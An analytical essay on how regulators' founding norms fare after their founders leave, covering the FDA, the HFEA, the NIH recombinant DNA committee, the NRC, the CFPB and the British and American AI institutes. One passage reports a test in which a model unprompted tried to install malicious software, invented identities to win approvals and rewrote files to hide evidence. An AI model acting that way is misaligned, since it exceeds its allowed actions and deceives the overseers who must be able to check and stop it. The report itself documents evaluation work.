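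Conceptual power helps explain how a norm can outlast its founders, because much of what sustains the norm is outside the agency. Companies organise their research by phase, investors value a drug by the phase it has reached, and medical schools teach the sequence. A commissioner who wanted to abolish the phases would have to change all of that and would risk the reputation that gives the office its influence. Legal authority may be part of the explanation too. Issues in Science and Technology's *Drug Kingpin* points out that Congress has given the agency new legal powers, such as dictating the wording of drug labels and requiring further trials after approval.

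A reputation for caution can also become a liability. During the AIDS crisis of the 1980s, patients protested that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was letting them die while it waited for proof. In 1992 the FDA introduced accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, and confirm the benefit later.

A related norm, the expectation of two trials, has fared worse. The 1962 law used the plural "investigations", and for decades the FDA took this to mean at least two convincing trials. The second trial reduced the risk that a useless drug would pass by luck. If companies tested 1,600 useless drugs, each with a 1 in 40 chance of passing a single trial, about 40 would pass under a one-trial rule and about one would pass under a rule requiring two independent trials. A single trial with a much stricter threshold could give the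 same protection against luck, but not against a mistake in how the researchers ran it.

From the 1990s the FDA increasingly accepted one trial for rare or fatal diseases, and Congress passed laws encouraging this. Over the past five years roughly 60% of novel drugs have won approval on a single study, according to The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026). In February 2026 the commissioner, Marty Makary, and a senior colleague, Vinay Prasad, made one trial plus supporting evidence the default for all new drugs. They announced the change in a medical journal instead of an official policy document, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals*.

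Most of the change had therefore happened through layering before displacement completed it. In BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*, a former drug-company executive said she had not run two trials for an approval since the 1990s, though she worked on cancer, where exceptions were most common. A consultant in the same article thought the number of one-trial approvals might not rise much, but that the burden of argument had shifted from companies defending a single trial to the FDA, which now has to explain why one isn't enough.

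Janet Woodcock, who led the FDA's drug centre for more than 20 years, thought the change made sense and would mainly affect drugs for common diseases. Those are the drugs that most people take, and the patients can usually wait for a second trial, so the case for an exception is weaker. BioSpace's *It's Official* (2026) reports that at least one senior official left because of the policy, much as one would expect where staff have come to value a practice for itself.

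The three phases remain in the regulations, and companies still follow them, but the FDA has fewer people to interpret the results. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes an agency still recovering from a mass departure of staff in 2025. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the agency had an acting commissioner again by December 2026, and that some analysts expected no permanent one before the end of President Trump's term.

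### Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research

The founding norm of Britain's embryo regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), is that nobody may keep a human embryo in a laboratory beyond 14 days. A government committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed this limit in 1984, six years after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation. Parliament put it into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which also created the HFEA. Keeping an embryo without the HFEA's licence is a crime, and the HFEA cannot license anyone to exceed the limit.

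Research must stop before day 14 if the primitive streak, a line of cells that marks the future axis of the body, appears earlier. After the streak forms, an embryo can no longer split into twins, so the committee could treat its appearance as the start of an individual's development. A fixed number of days was also easy for inspectors and the public to understand. The limit was a compromise between people who wanted no research on embryos and scientists who wanted the freedom to do it. In 1985 a bill to ban the research won strong initial support in the House of Commons.

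Warnock's formal role ended when her committee reported, and the HFEA's first chair, Colin Campbell, left in 1994. The 14-day limit has stood through every change of government since. But according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, there was no scientific prospect of keeping embryos alive past 14 days until two research papers appeared in 2016. Compliance before then is therefore weak evidence that the limit can withstand pressure.

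The decade since 2016 is a better test, because researchers now destroy embryos at 14 days to obey the law, not because the embryos would die anyway. Many scientists want to study later stages to understand miscarriage and congenital disorders. The Progress Educational Trust, a charity that supports extending the limit, says it also discourages projects that would only come close to it.

The HFEA itself now wants the limit extended but has no power to change it, so the law, rather than the regulator's loyalty to its founding rule, is keeping the limit in place. The HFEA called for wider reform of the Act in 2023, and according to PoliticsHome the government had still not formally replied when the magazine covered the subject. HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 11 March 2026* (2026) record that its chair and chief executive raised reform again with the health department's chief scientific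 adviser in March 2026.

That June a member of the House of Lords proposed letting ministers extend the limit by statutory instrument, a short legal order that needs no new Act, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026). This would remove much of the limit's protection. At present a minister who wants 28 days must find time for a bill, and members of Parliament can attach amendments on anything else in the Act. With the new power, the minister could put only that change to a vote.

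The limit has also survived abroad where legislators were already rewriting the law. On 10 November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos purely for research, but kept the 14-day limit (Infobae, *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos*, 2026). The Dutch government's health advisers had earlier recommended 28 days (Bristows, *Human embryo research*). Many countries that allow embryo research also use 14 days, so legislators can defend that limit by pointing to the other countries, but have to justify a different limit if they propose 21 or 28 days.

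It is less clear whether the limit still serves its purpose. The Nuffield Council's director, Danielle Hamm, suggested that the basic ethical considerations may have changed little since 1990, although science and social attitudes have changed. The council planned to publish a full review in autumn 2026, after consulting a citizens' summit of more than 100 people. In its briefing to the Lords, *House of Lords debate* (2026), the HFEA asked for new powers over online clinics and new penalties but defended the embryo's special status.

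A growing area of research uses structures grown from stem cells that mimic an early embryo. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics explains that British law does not cover these models, which may come to resemble real embryos closely or even become able to feel pain. A voluntary code has applied to the work since 2024. The council opposes simply treating the models as embryos, because a similar reading of the law effectively halted the research in Australia. The 14-day limit is the best preserved of the five norms, but it is open to policy drift. If Parliament does nothing, scientists can obey the limit while doing more and more of the work that worried its founders on models the Act doesn't mention.

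### The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

In 1974 a group of American scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to pause certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. That October the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. Scientists agreed on an outline of rules at a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, and NIH issued guidelines in June 1976.

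The guidelines assigned experiments to four levels of containment according to their estimated danger, and banned some experiments altogether. The levels ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory where people worked carefully, to P4, a sealed laboratory of the kind used for the deadliest pathogens. Under the founding norm of open, case-by-case review, researchers brought doubtful cases to the committee, which discussed them in public.

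NIH enforced the guidelines through its funding, which an institution could lose by breaking them. In 1977 Congress considered several bills that would have extended the rules to everyone, but it passed none. Companies that took no NIH money could follow the guidelines voluntarily, and many did, partly because they feared legislation and local bans. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had halted some of the research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1976.

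The rules began to loosen while the founders were still in charge. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director who issued the guidelines, approved the first major relaxation in 1978 and stayed until 1981. Evidence had changed people's minds. In one test, researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that it infected mice far less readily than the virus did. As years passed without an accident, the committee exempted most laboratory experiments from review. The founders had asked for a pause because they did not know how dangerous the work was, so these changes were arguably faithful to their purpose.

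The committee might have faded away then, but in the 1980s it began reviewing plans to insert genes into human patients. A research team at an NIH-funded institution had to submit its plan, answer members' questions at an open meeting and wait for the NIH director's decision. The first approved treatment, for a girl with a severe immune disorder, began in 1990. The FDA also had to approve each trial, but it reviewed them in private because the law protects companies' trade secrets. The committee was now applying its founding practice of open review to gene therapy, and its meetings were the only place where outsiders could watch experts question a trial before it started.

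The committee's weakness was that it duplicated another reviewer's work. Researchers and companies complained about having to satisfy both, and in 1996 Harold Varmus, then director of NIH, proposed to abolish the committee. He kept a smaller version after objections, but in 1997 it lost its power to approve or reject trials. From then on it discussed only unusual cases and gave advice.

Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in September 1999. The committee had reviewed the trial in public in 1995, and the researchers had agreed to its request not to infuse the altered virus directly into the liver. The FDA later had them return to infusing it there, and nobody told the committee. After the death, NIH asked for overdue reports from trials that used the same kind of virus. Researchers had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events,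 even though the written rule requiring them to report had been in force throughout.

The scandal revived the committee for a while, and NIH required researchers to complete the committee's review before enrolling patients. But gene therapy became more familiar, the FDA hired more specialists, and in 2013 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government on health, recommended that the committee examine only exceptional trials. In 2018 the heads of NIH and the FDA jointly proposed ending the committee's role in reviewing trials. NIH did so in 2019 and turned the committee into a general advisory panel on new biotechnology. NIH kept the laboratory guidelines but ended the public review of cases that had accompanied them.

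No single departure explains this. Successive NIH directors could shrink the committee because its powers came from NIH. No Act of Congress required public review, so NIH could abolish it without outside approval. The case also shows how hard it is to tell decay from learning. NIH mostly relaxed the laboratory rules after evidence emerged that the danger was small. Its decision to end public review of individual trials had more to do with convenience than with danger, and nothing has replaced that review.

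### Separating nuclear promotion from nuclear safety

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission had to both encourage civilian nuclear power and keep it safe. By the early 1970s critics inside and outside the agency argued that its enthusiasm for reactors was affecting its judgement of them. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 split the commission up. From January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulated civilian reactors, while another agency, which soon became part of the Department of Energy, took over development. The NRC's founding norm was that the people who judge a reactor's safety should not also have the job of promoting it.

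The norm had a firm basis in law, but the NRC took over the old commission's regulatory employees and rulebook, and its first chairman, William Anders, had been a member of the old commission. Anders left in 1976. Three years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny investigated and concluded that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced how the NRC regulated.

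Congress had thus adopted a new norm, but much of the old practice continued. Imprinting here worked against the new agency's founders. Selznick's theory would also predict this, because legislators moved employees to a new agency without changing what they valued. The Three Mile Island accident changed practice more than the statute had. After it, the NRC tightened its rules on operator training, emergency planning and control-room design, and put more effort into learning from minor failures. This fits well with Marquis and Tilcsik's idea that a crisis can open an organisation to a second imprint.

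For the next four decades, critics usually complained that the NRC was too slow and too strict. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act with support from both parties. The Act required the agency to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. Congress kept the NRC separate from the energy department, but moved its stated purpose some way towards promoting nuclear power, the role that the 1974 Act had removed.

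President Trump went much further in May 2025. His Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations, with proposals due in nine months and final rules in 18, according to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)*. The following month he dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson before Hanson's term ended.

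The first results came in March 2026, when the NRC finished a new licensing route for advanced reactors. Its draft had required plants to keep the public's radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", meaning that an operator already below the legal limit must still cut doses further where it reasonably can. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that the final version drops this requirement and refers to the NRC's general radiation standards instead. In July the agency proposed 17 more changes in a 553-page document. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the package would remove "unnecessary conservatism", according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

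A rule reported in FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* bears most directly on the founding norm. It lets companies applying for a commercial licence reuse test data and analysis from reactor projects of the energy and defence departments. The NRC may therefore now rely on evidence from the Department of Energy, which inherited the old commission's promotional work when Congress separated that work from regulation. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that this could bypass independent oversight, partly because some of the data may be classified. The NRC answered that it would still review every application itself, and added a passage confirming that safety standards had not changed.

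Both could be right, since a reviewer can take another agency's data and still examine it properly. But a proper examination requires time and expertise, and the NRC is losing experienced staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that "very senior, most experienced folks" had left and that interns and fellows would take their places. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts.

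Public procedure has so far softened the changes slightly. In November the NRC adopted rules to speed up hearings in which outsiders challenge a licence, most of which are due to finish within 12 or 18 months. It had also proposed limits on people who appear without a lawyer, but dropped them from the final version, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Objectors got the opening that McCubbins and colleagues described, but the president set the direction and they could change only details.

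The 1974 split remains law, and the two agencies are still separate. The NRC has not yet carried out reviews under the new rules, and those reviews will determine whether the separation still does what its founders wanted.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010, after the financial crisis, to supervise lenders and enforce consumer law. Its designers used structural choice about as fully as American law allows. Most agencies must ask Congress for money every year, but the CFPB draws its budget, up to a cap, from the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Its single director served a five-year term, and the president could dismiss a director only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The founding norm was that banks should have a supervisor that neither Congress nor the White House could easily defund or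 dismiss.

Elizabeth Warren, who proposed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and assembled its first staff, left in 2011. Richard Cordray, its first director, resigned in November 2017, and President Trump appointed Mick Mulvaney, a longstanding critic of the bureau, as acting director. Mulvaney requested no new money for the first quarter of 2018 and spent the bureau's reserves instead. The bureau brought no new enforcement cases for several months, although the law had not changed.

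The Supreme Court removed one of the two protections in June 2020. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* it held, by five votes to four, that Congress could not shield a single director with such wide powers from dismissal by the president. The Court left the rest of the agency intact. President Biden used the ruling in January 2021, when he asked for the resignation of Trump's director and got it the same day, and Trump used it to dismiss Biden's director in February 2025.

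In 2024 the Court upheld the bureau's other protection, its funding from the Federal Reserve. But the two protections had depended on each other. The funding law directs the Federal Reserve to pay what the director determines to be reasonably necessary, which protects the bureau from a hostile Congress as long as the director wants the money. Once a president could install any director he liked, he could choose one who would not request the funding.

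Russell Vought, who also ran the White House budget office, became the bureau's acting director in February 2025 and tried to dismiss most of its staff. After courts stopped him, the administration turned to the wording of the law that funds the bureau from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings". According to ABA Banking Journal's *Nonprofit organizations sue CFPB over alleged attempts to defund itself* (2026), the bureau had long taken this to mean all the central bank's revenue. In November 2025 it decided that earnings exist only when revenue exceeds interest expenses. If the Federal Reserve takes in $100 billion and pays $110 billion in interest, it has $100 billion in earnings under the old reading but none under the new one, so the bureau cannot draw any money.

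Judges rejected this repeatedly. In December 2025 Judge Amy Berman Jackson wrote that the only new circumstance was the administration's determination to eliminate the agency (Sneed, *Judge rebuffs Trump administration’s latest attempt to shut down consumer protection watchdog*, 2025). A court in California ruled the same way in March 2026, as NCRC recounts from the winning side in *A Win for Consumers* (2026). In September a court in Oregon became the third to do so and the first to find that withholding the request also violated the Constitution (Legal 500, *Court Vacates CFPB Director’s Bid To Zero Out Funds*, 2026). In June an appeals court had blocked the dismissal of nearly two-thirds of the workforce (Berry, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*, 2026).

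The courts could preserve the CFPB but not make it supervise anyone. Vought obeyed Jackson's order in January 2026 by requesting $145 million for the quarter, a bit more than half of what the bureau had previously needed, according to The MortgagePoint's *Vought Requests $145M in Federal Reserve Funding for CFPB* (2026). The same article says the bureau's examinations of banks had reportedly stopped. Congress had also cut the bureau's funding cap by almost half in July 2025. As he prepared to leave the post, Vought told a House panel that the bureau should not "exist in its current form", Law360's *'Bind Our Agency'* reports.

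This looks like a nearly pure case of coalition drift. The bureau's practice changed when the president did, in both directions, while the staff and most of the statute stayed the same. Without the founders' protections, however, Congress could have ended the bureau's funding in an ordinary budget, and the groups that sued would have had no funding law to enforce. A future director who wants to supervise banks will inherit a working legal mandate, but perhaps few people who know how to use it.

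### The cases side by side

| Founding norm | Anchor | Main later pressure | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA: test drugs on people in stages | Statute, regulations and reputation | Patients and companies wanting faster approval; loss of staff | Phases survive in wording and practice; two-trial default gone |
| HFEA: no embryo kept beyond 14 days | Criminal law | Better laboratory methods; the regulator's own wish to extend | Wording and practice intact; embryo models escape the purpose |
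| Recombinant DNA committee: public review of each case | NIH policy and funding | Evidence of low risk; duplication with the FDA | Case review ended in 2019; laboratory guidelines outlived it |
| NRC: keep safety apart from promotion | Statute | Demand for faster licensing; presidential orders | Separate agencies remain; practice and purpose under strain |
| CFPB: supervision insulated from politics | Funding law and protected director | *Seila Law*; hostile presidents | Funding law stands; director's protection gone; practice badly reduced |

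The five cases in the table cannot be used to estimate how often founding norms last, because the table includes only bodies whose norms were clear enough to name and whose later history attracted courts, scholars and journalists. An agency that quietly stopped following an obscure rule in its third year would not be in it. Even a random sample would be too small, since if three of five randomly chosen norms survived, the true survival rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

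Cases are better at showing that something can happen and how. The CFPB alone disproves the claim that a protected budget guarantees an active agency. The NIH guidelines began to loosen before their founders left, so the founders' exit cannot have started the loosening. Enforcement at the CFPB fell within weeks of Cordray's departure, but his departure mattered because it gave an opponent the right to choose his successor. It might have changed very little under a friendly president.

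The cases are weaker evidence of what would have happened otherwise. We can't know whether the 14-day limit would have lasted in a code of practice instead of an Act. The comparison with the recombinant DNA committee suggests that the Act made a difference, since heads of agencies could end the committee's norm, while the HFEA cannot even amend the 14-day limit. But the two norms also differed in cost, subject and country.

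### Where AI differs

About 25 years passed before researchers could reach the HFEA's limit. AI oversight bodies have had far less time. A drug remains the same molecule from phase 1 to phase 3, but a developer can update a model between testing and release. A number fixed in a statute could be out of date before the statute takes effect. The FDA's history is more useful here because Congress required good evidence and let the agency's staff decide what counted as a good trial.

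The older regulators also oversaw far more organisations than AI institutes do. The FDA deals with hundreds of drug companies, so if one refused to cooperate, FDA staff would still practise their methods on the others. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so an institute that loses access to one of them loses a large part of its work. One advantage of having so few companies is that everyone notices when one drops out.

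The largest difference is that the AI institutes depend on developers' goodwill. A drug company cannot sell a drug without the FDA's approval, and a university that defied the recombinant DNA guidelines risked its grants. An AI institute with only voluntary agreements can neither block a product nor withhold grants. The closest comparison among the five is the recombinant DNA committee's dealings with private companies, which cooperated partly to avoid stricter regulation. If AI developers behave the same way, they should keep granting access while they expect refusal to lead to legislation, and become less willing once they stop expecting it. This evidence is weak, because the companies of the 1970s also had little to lose by complying with rules that were already being loosened.

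Carpenter's account applies only partly to AI institutes. The FDA's reputation mattered to companies because they needed its approval. An institute without a veto has to earn respect in some other way, perhaps through the quality of its tests. It also has fewer chances to earn respect publicly. Americans could see that Kelsey had refused to approve the drug and that it had caused harm in other countries. If an institute's testers find a dangerous flaw and the developer quietly fixes it before release, almost nobody learns that the institute was right.

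## The British and American AI institutes after their first leaders left

Britain and the United States both announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The founders wanted each institute to measure what new models can do and to advise the government. Unlike the European Union's AI Office, neither institute got any power to enforce its findings. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reports that the British institute "does not approve or ban AI models". Nobody in the federal government or at the leading developers has a legal duty to listen to the American institute, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

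The first American director left in February 2025 and the first British director in September 2025. A year later the British institute was still publishing test results, while the American one had almost stopped. The two institutes are easier to compare with each other than with the older regulators, because they started at the same time, tested some of the same models and had little basis in statute.

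Both institutes began with roughly the same four norms. Staff would test models before release, publish at least some results, keep some distance from political offices and study a wide range of risks. Distance from political offices was always the weakest norm, since both institutes are part of government departments.

### Britain's taskforce and its founders

British ministers announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023 and appointed Ian Hogarth to chair it in June. Hogarth was a technology investor who had recently argued in the Financial Times for slowing the race towards very powerful AI. He reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, and recruited researchers from AI companies and universities, including Jade Leung from OpenAI. When the taskforce became the institute that November, its director was Oliver Ilott, a civil servant.

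Rishi Sunak's government, which had asked for the tests, lost power eight months later. The Labour government that followed kept the institute and left Hogarth and Ilott in charge of the testing.

### From "Safety" to "Security"

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, quoted Kyle promising that the institute's work "won't change" and Hogarth saying its focus had been on security "from the start". The government also announced a team to work with the Home Office on studying criminal misuse of AI, including its use to make child sexual abuse images, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

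Kyle's promise did not match the founding text, which had listed bias among the harms to society that the institute would test for. The promise was more accurate about the rest of the institute's work. Kyle (2025) set out the new scope ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. Other programmes in his department would deal with bias. The institute would keep studying possible dangers from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. He had also told it to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from anywhere.

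The institute therefore dropped bias and took up another subject, but it kept the founders' main aim of minimising surprise. Dropping bias matters only if the institute would otherwise have done much work on it, and nobody outside it can measure that.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, welcomed signs that the British institute might examine the use of AI in defence. But she warned that superficial checks made in the name of security could give these systems "a clean chit before they are ready", and she wanted evaluation insulated from partnerships with industry. On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to use AI in public services and help the economy grow. A separate government unit negotiated the agreement, which gives the institute some distance, but the ministers who oversee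 the institute's testing of Anthropic now also wanted the company's investment and goodwill.

Hogarth and Ilott were both still in post when Kyle dropped bias from the scope. Neither man's departure can explain the decision.

### A director from the intelligence services

Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Ilott as interim director in September 2025. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* first reported the appointment, which the institute confirmed only after the magazine asked. Ilott had been promoted to interim director general for AI in the department that houses the institute. This is a weak example of a founder leaving, because although he no longer ran the tests, he was still well placed to defend how his former staff ran them.

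Other senior people also changed roles. Leung, by then the institute's chief technology officer, had become the Prime Minister's AI adviser in August while keeping her job at the institute. Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in a reshuffle, and Kanishka Narayan became the minister responsible for the institute. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, removed Kendall and promoted Narayan to AI minister, according to Роюк's *В уряді Великобританії з'явився міністр з питань ШІ*. Burnham was the third prime minister the institute had worked under in less than three years.

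Its staff kept testing and publishing through all of this. In April 2026 they evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. Kendall said the work had attracted interest from many other countries (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). In another test, Mythos tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions and rewrote files to hide the evidence. Nobody had told it to do any of this, according to Eastern Eye, and the researchers stopped the test after about an hour. In October the institute issued technical guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate models (Daws, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, 2026).

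The institute kept publishing reports under Beaumont, even though a director from an intelligence agency might have been expected to favour secrecy. This is decent evidence that publication did not depend on Ilott. It is not conclusive, because outsiders see only what the institute chooses to release and could not tell if it were withholding a growing number of findings.

The British institute's funding also grew. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that the institute received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. In October 2026 ministers announced another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

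### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

The British institute's budget and staff could not protect it from decisions made in Washington. The first warning came in June 2026, when US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models and to prevent foreign nationals from using them (Global Government Forum, *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models*, 2026). Anthropic disabled access to both models.

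In September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model, Mythos 5.1, to the British institute. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes British fears that only the US government would review the most advanced models in future. In a published letter, the institute wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. Reports that month attributed the restriction to a White House request that Anthropic and OpenAI hold back new models.

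Anthropic remained open to some outside testing. Semafor reports that on 9 September the company promised "wide-ranging access" to an organisation that had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI.

In October, Narayan announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and working with the US government, according to The Indian Express. He did not list every model, so it was unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Narayan was confident about future testing but said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

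The institute's agreements, director and purpose stayed the same during the dispute. Its founding text had committed it only to "seek" access, which it continued to do. The practice stopped because a foreign government asked two companies to stop it.

In April, Kendall had talked of working with France, Germany and Canada. In May, Britain signed a partnership with Australia's new institute to exchange research, methods and staff, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. That should help improve the quality of tests, but none of those countries can order Anthropic or OpenAI to hand over a model.

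### The American institute under Elizabeth Kelly

Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser in President Biden's White House, became the American institute's first director in February 2024. That August she secured agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major models before and after release. In November and December the British and American institutes published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. These public reports on American companies' newest models are the best benchmark for the institute's publishing under Kelly.

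Congress had not passed a law establishing the institute. Axios traces it to Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025. Kelly left the following month. The new administration could have closed the institute without asking Congress.

In June 2025 Lutnick kept the American institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Under Kelly, its concerns had also included individual rights and public safety. The British government had renamed its own institute less than four months earlier and narrowed its scope in a similar way. Kelly had left before the American change, but the first British director was still in his post when his institute was renamed. Since the two governments were also of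 different parties, a shift in political preferences explains the changes better than the departure of either director.

Trump's AI Action Plan then also directed the centre to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and, where appropriate, to publish the results. According to Axios, the centre continued testing, although observers had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI. It also published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek and asked for comments on how to deploy AI agents securely.

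### Three leaders in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre, but he lasted only four days. A department official told The Daily Signal that the department had "decided to move in a different direction" while Burns was still in the process of joining (*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that the White House had him removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was in open dispute.

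His replacement, Chris Fall, had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of the centre's parent body, NIST, became acting director while keeping his NIST job. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), a senior Democrat in the House of Representatives, cited reports that the White House had forced out both Burns and Fall. A Commerce Department spokesperson told MeriTalk only that Fall was stepping down.

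The May agreements extended the centre's norm of testing before release from two developers to five, more than a year after Kelly left. Axios reports that the renegotiated terms for Anthropic and OpenAI reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. Also in May, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the three new agreements and gave no reason.

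In June the American government showed that it could stop a model without giving much weight to the results of the office it had created to measure models. The Commerce Department issued the order that took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, but the centre inside that department was only peripherally involved. Transformer reports that the centre's staff seem to have tested the model days earlier and that Fall had reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. Yet the decision came out of a contest for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

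### Who stopped the reports

Amrith Ramkumar, citing anonymous sources, reported in The Wall Street Journal on 9 June 2026 that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause was to last while the government carried out an executive order Trump had signed on 2 June, and the centre would keep testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

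The order required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Some officials complained to the Journal that the centre already did the work the order gave to a new group. The choice of CISA was also odd because the administration had cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a legal research institute.

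The argument for more secrecy was serious. Officials feared that people would use models like Mythos to attack computer systems or develop biological weapons, and a detailed report on what a model does well could help them do so. But the British institute had faced the same problem with the same family of models and published selected findings anyway, so an institute could keep some details secret without withholding everything.

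Members of both parties objected. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios to let the centre publish as much as possible. Budd agreed that the NSA's expertise was needed but argued that published findings help other researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. Khanna asked Lutnick in August to justify the halt.

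The halt was only partial. In July the two institutes published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. But Khanna complained that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although Trump had asked for them in his own action plan.

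The evaluations from 2025 and 2026 that Budd and Khanna name are all of Chinese models, whereas the joint reports under Kelly were about American ones. Publication may therefore have been narrowing, even before Cairncross's instruction, towards results that embarrass a rival country rather than American companies. This is more a suspicion than a finding, because two letters from politicians worried about China are a skewed sample.

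The White House soon kept the rules secret too. On 4 August it met developers to go over its new framework for reviewing models before release, which it had no plans to publish. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objecting to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Semafor reported that organisations from the left and the right jointly asked for the framework to be released.

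### Closer to the White House

In late September the centre took its present name, CAISSI, after the president ordered that "Super Intelligence" be used in place of "AI". NIST also retitled its general page on AI, first published in 2017, *Super intelligence*. In the page's description, NIST still promises research, testing, guidelines and standards.

The more important change was in who managed the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a 12 October report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A Commerce Department official told The Information that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to co-manage the centre. If that is right, Cairncross already had a part in running the centre when he helped to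 silence it in June.

Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) followed in November, citing two former officials who described an informal request to report to a White House office. Neither story showed that the centre had been formally transferred. It still belonged to the Commerce Department, and Raman was still acting director.

Supporters of the move have a reasonable case. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. The June episode fits that complaint, because the people who knew most about Mythos 5 had little say in what happened to it. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could raise the centre's profile and perhaps its funding. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence,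 in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force that reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. A testing office several layers down in another department could easily have no contact with that force.

At the British institute, Hogarth answered to the Prime Minister from the beginning, and Leung advised a later Prime Minister while serving as chief technology officer. Transformer lists such links among the reasons the British institute has more influence across government than its American counterpart. These links did not stop the British institute from publishing.

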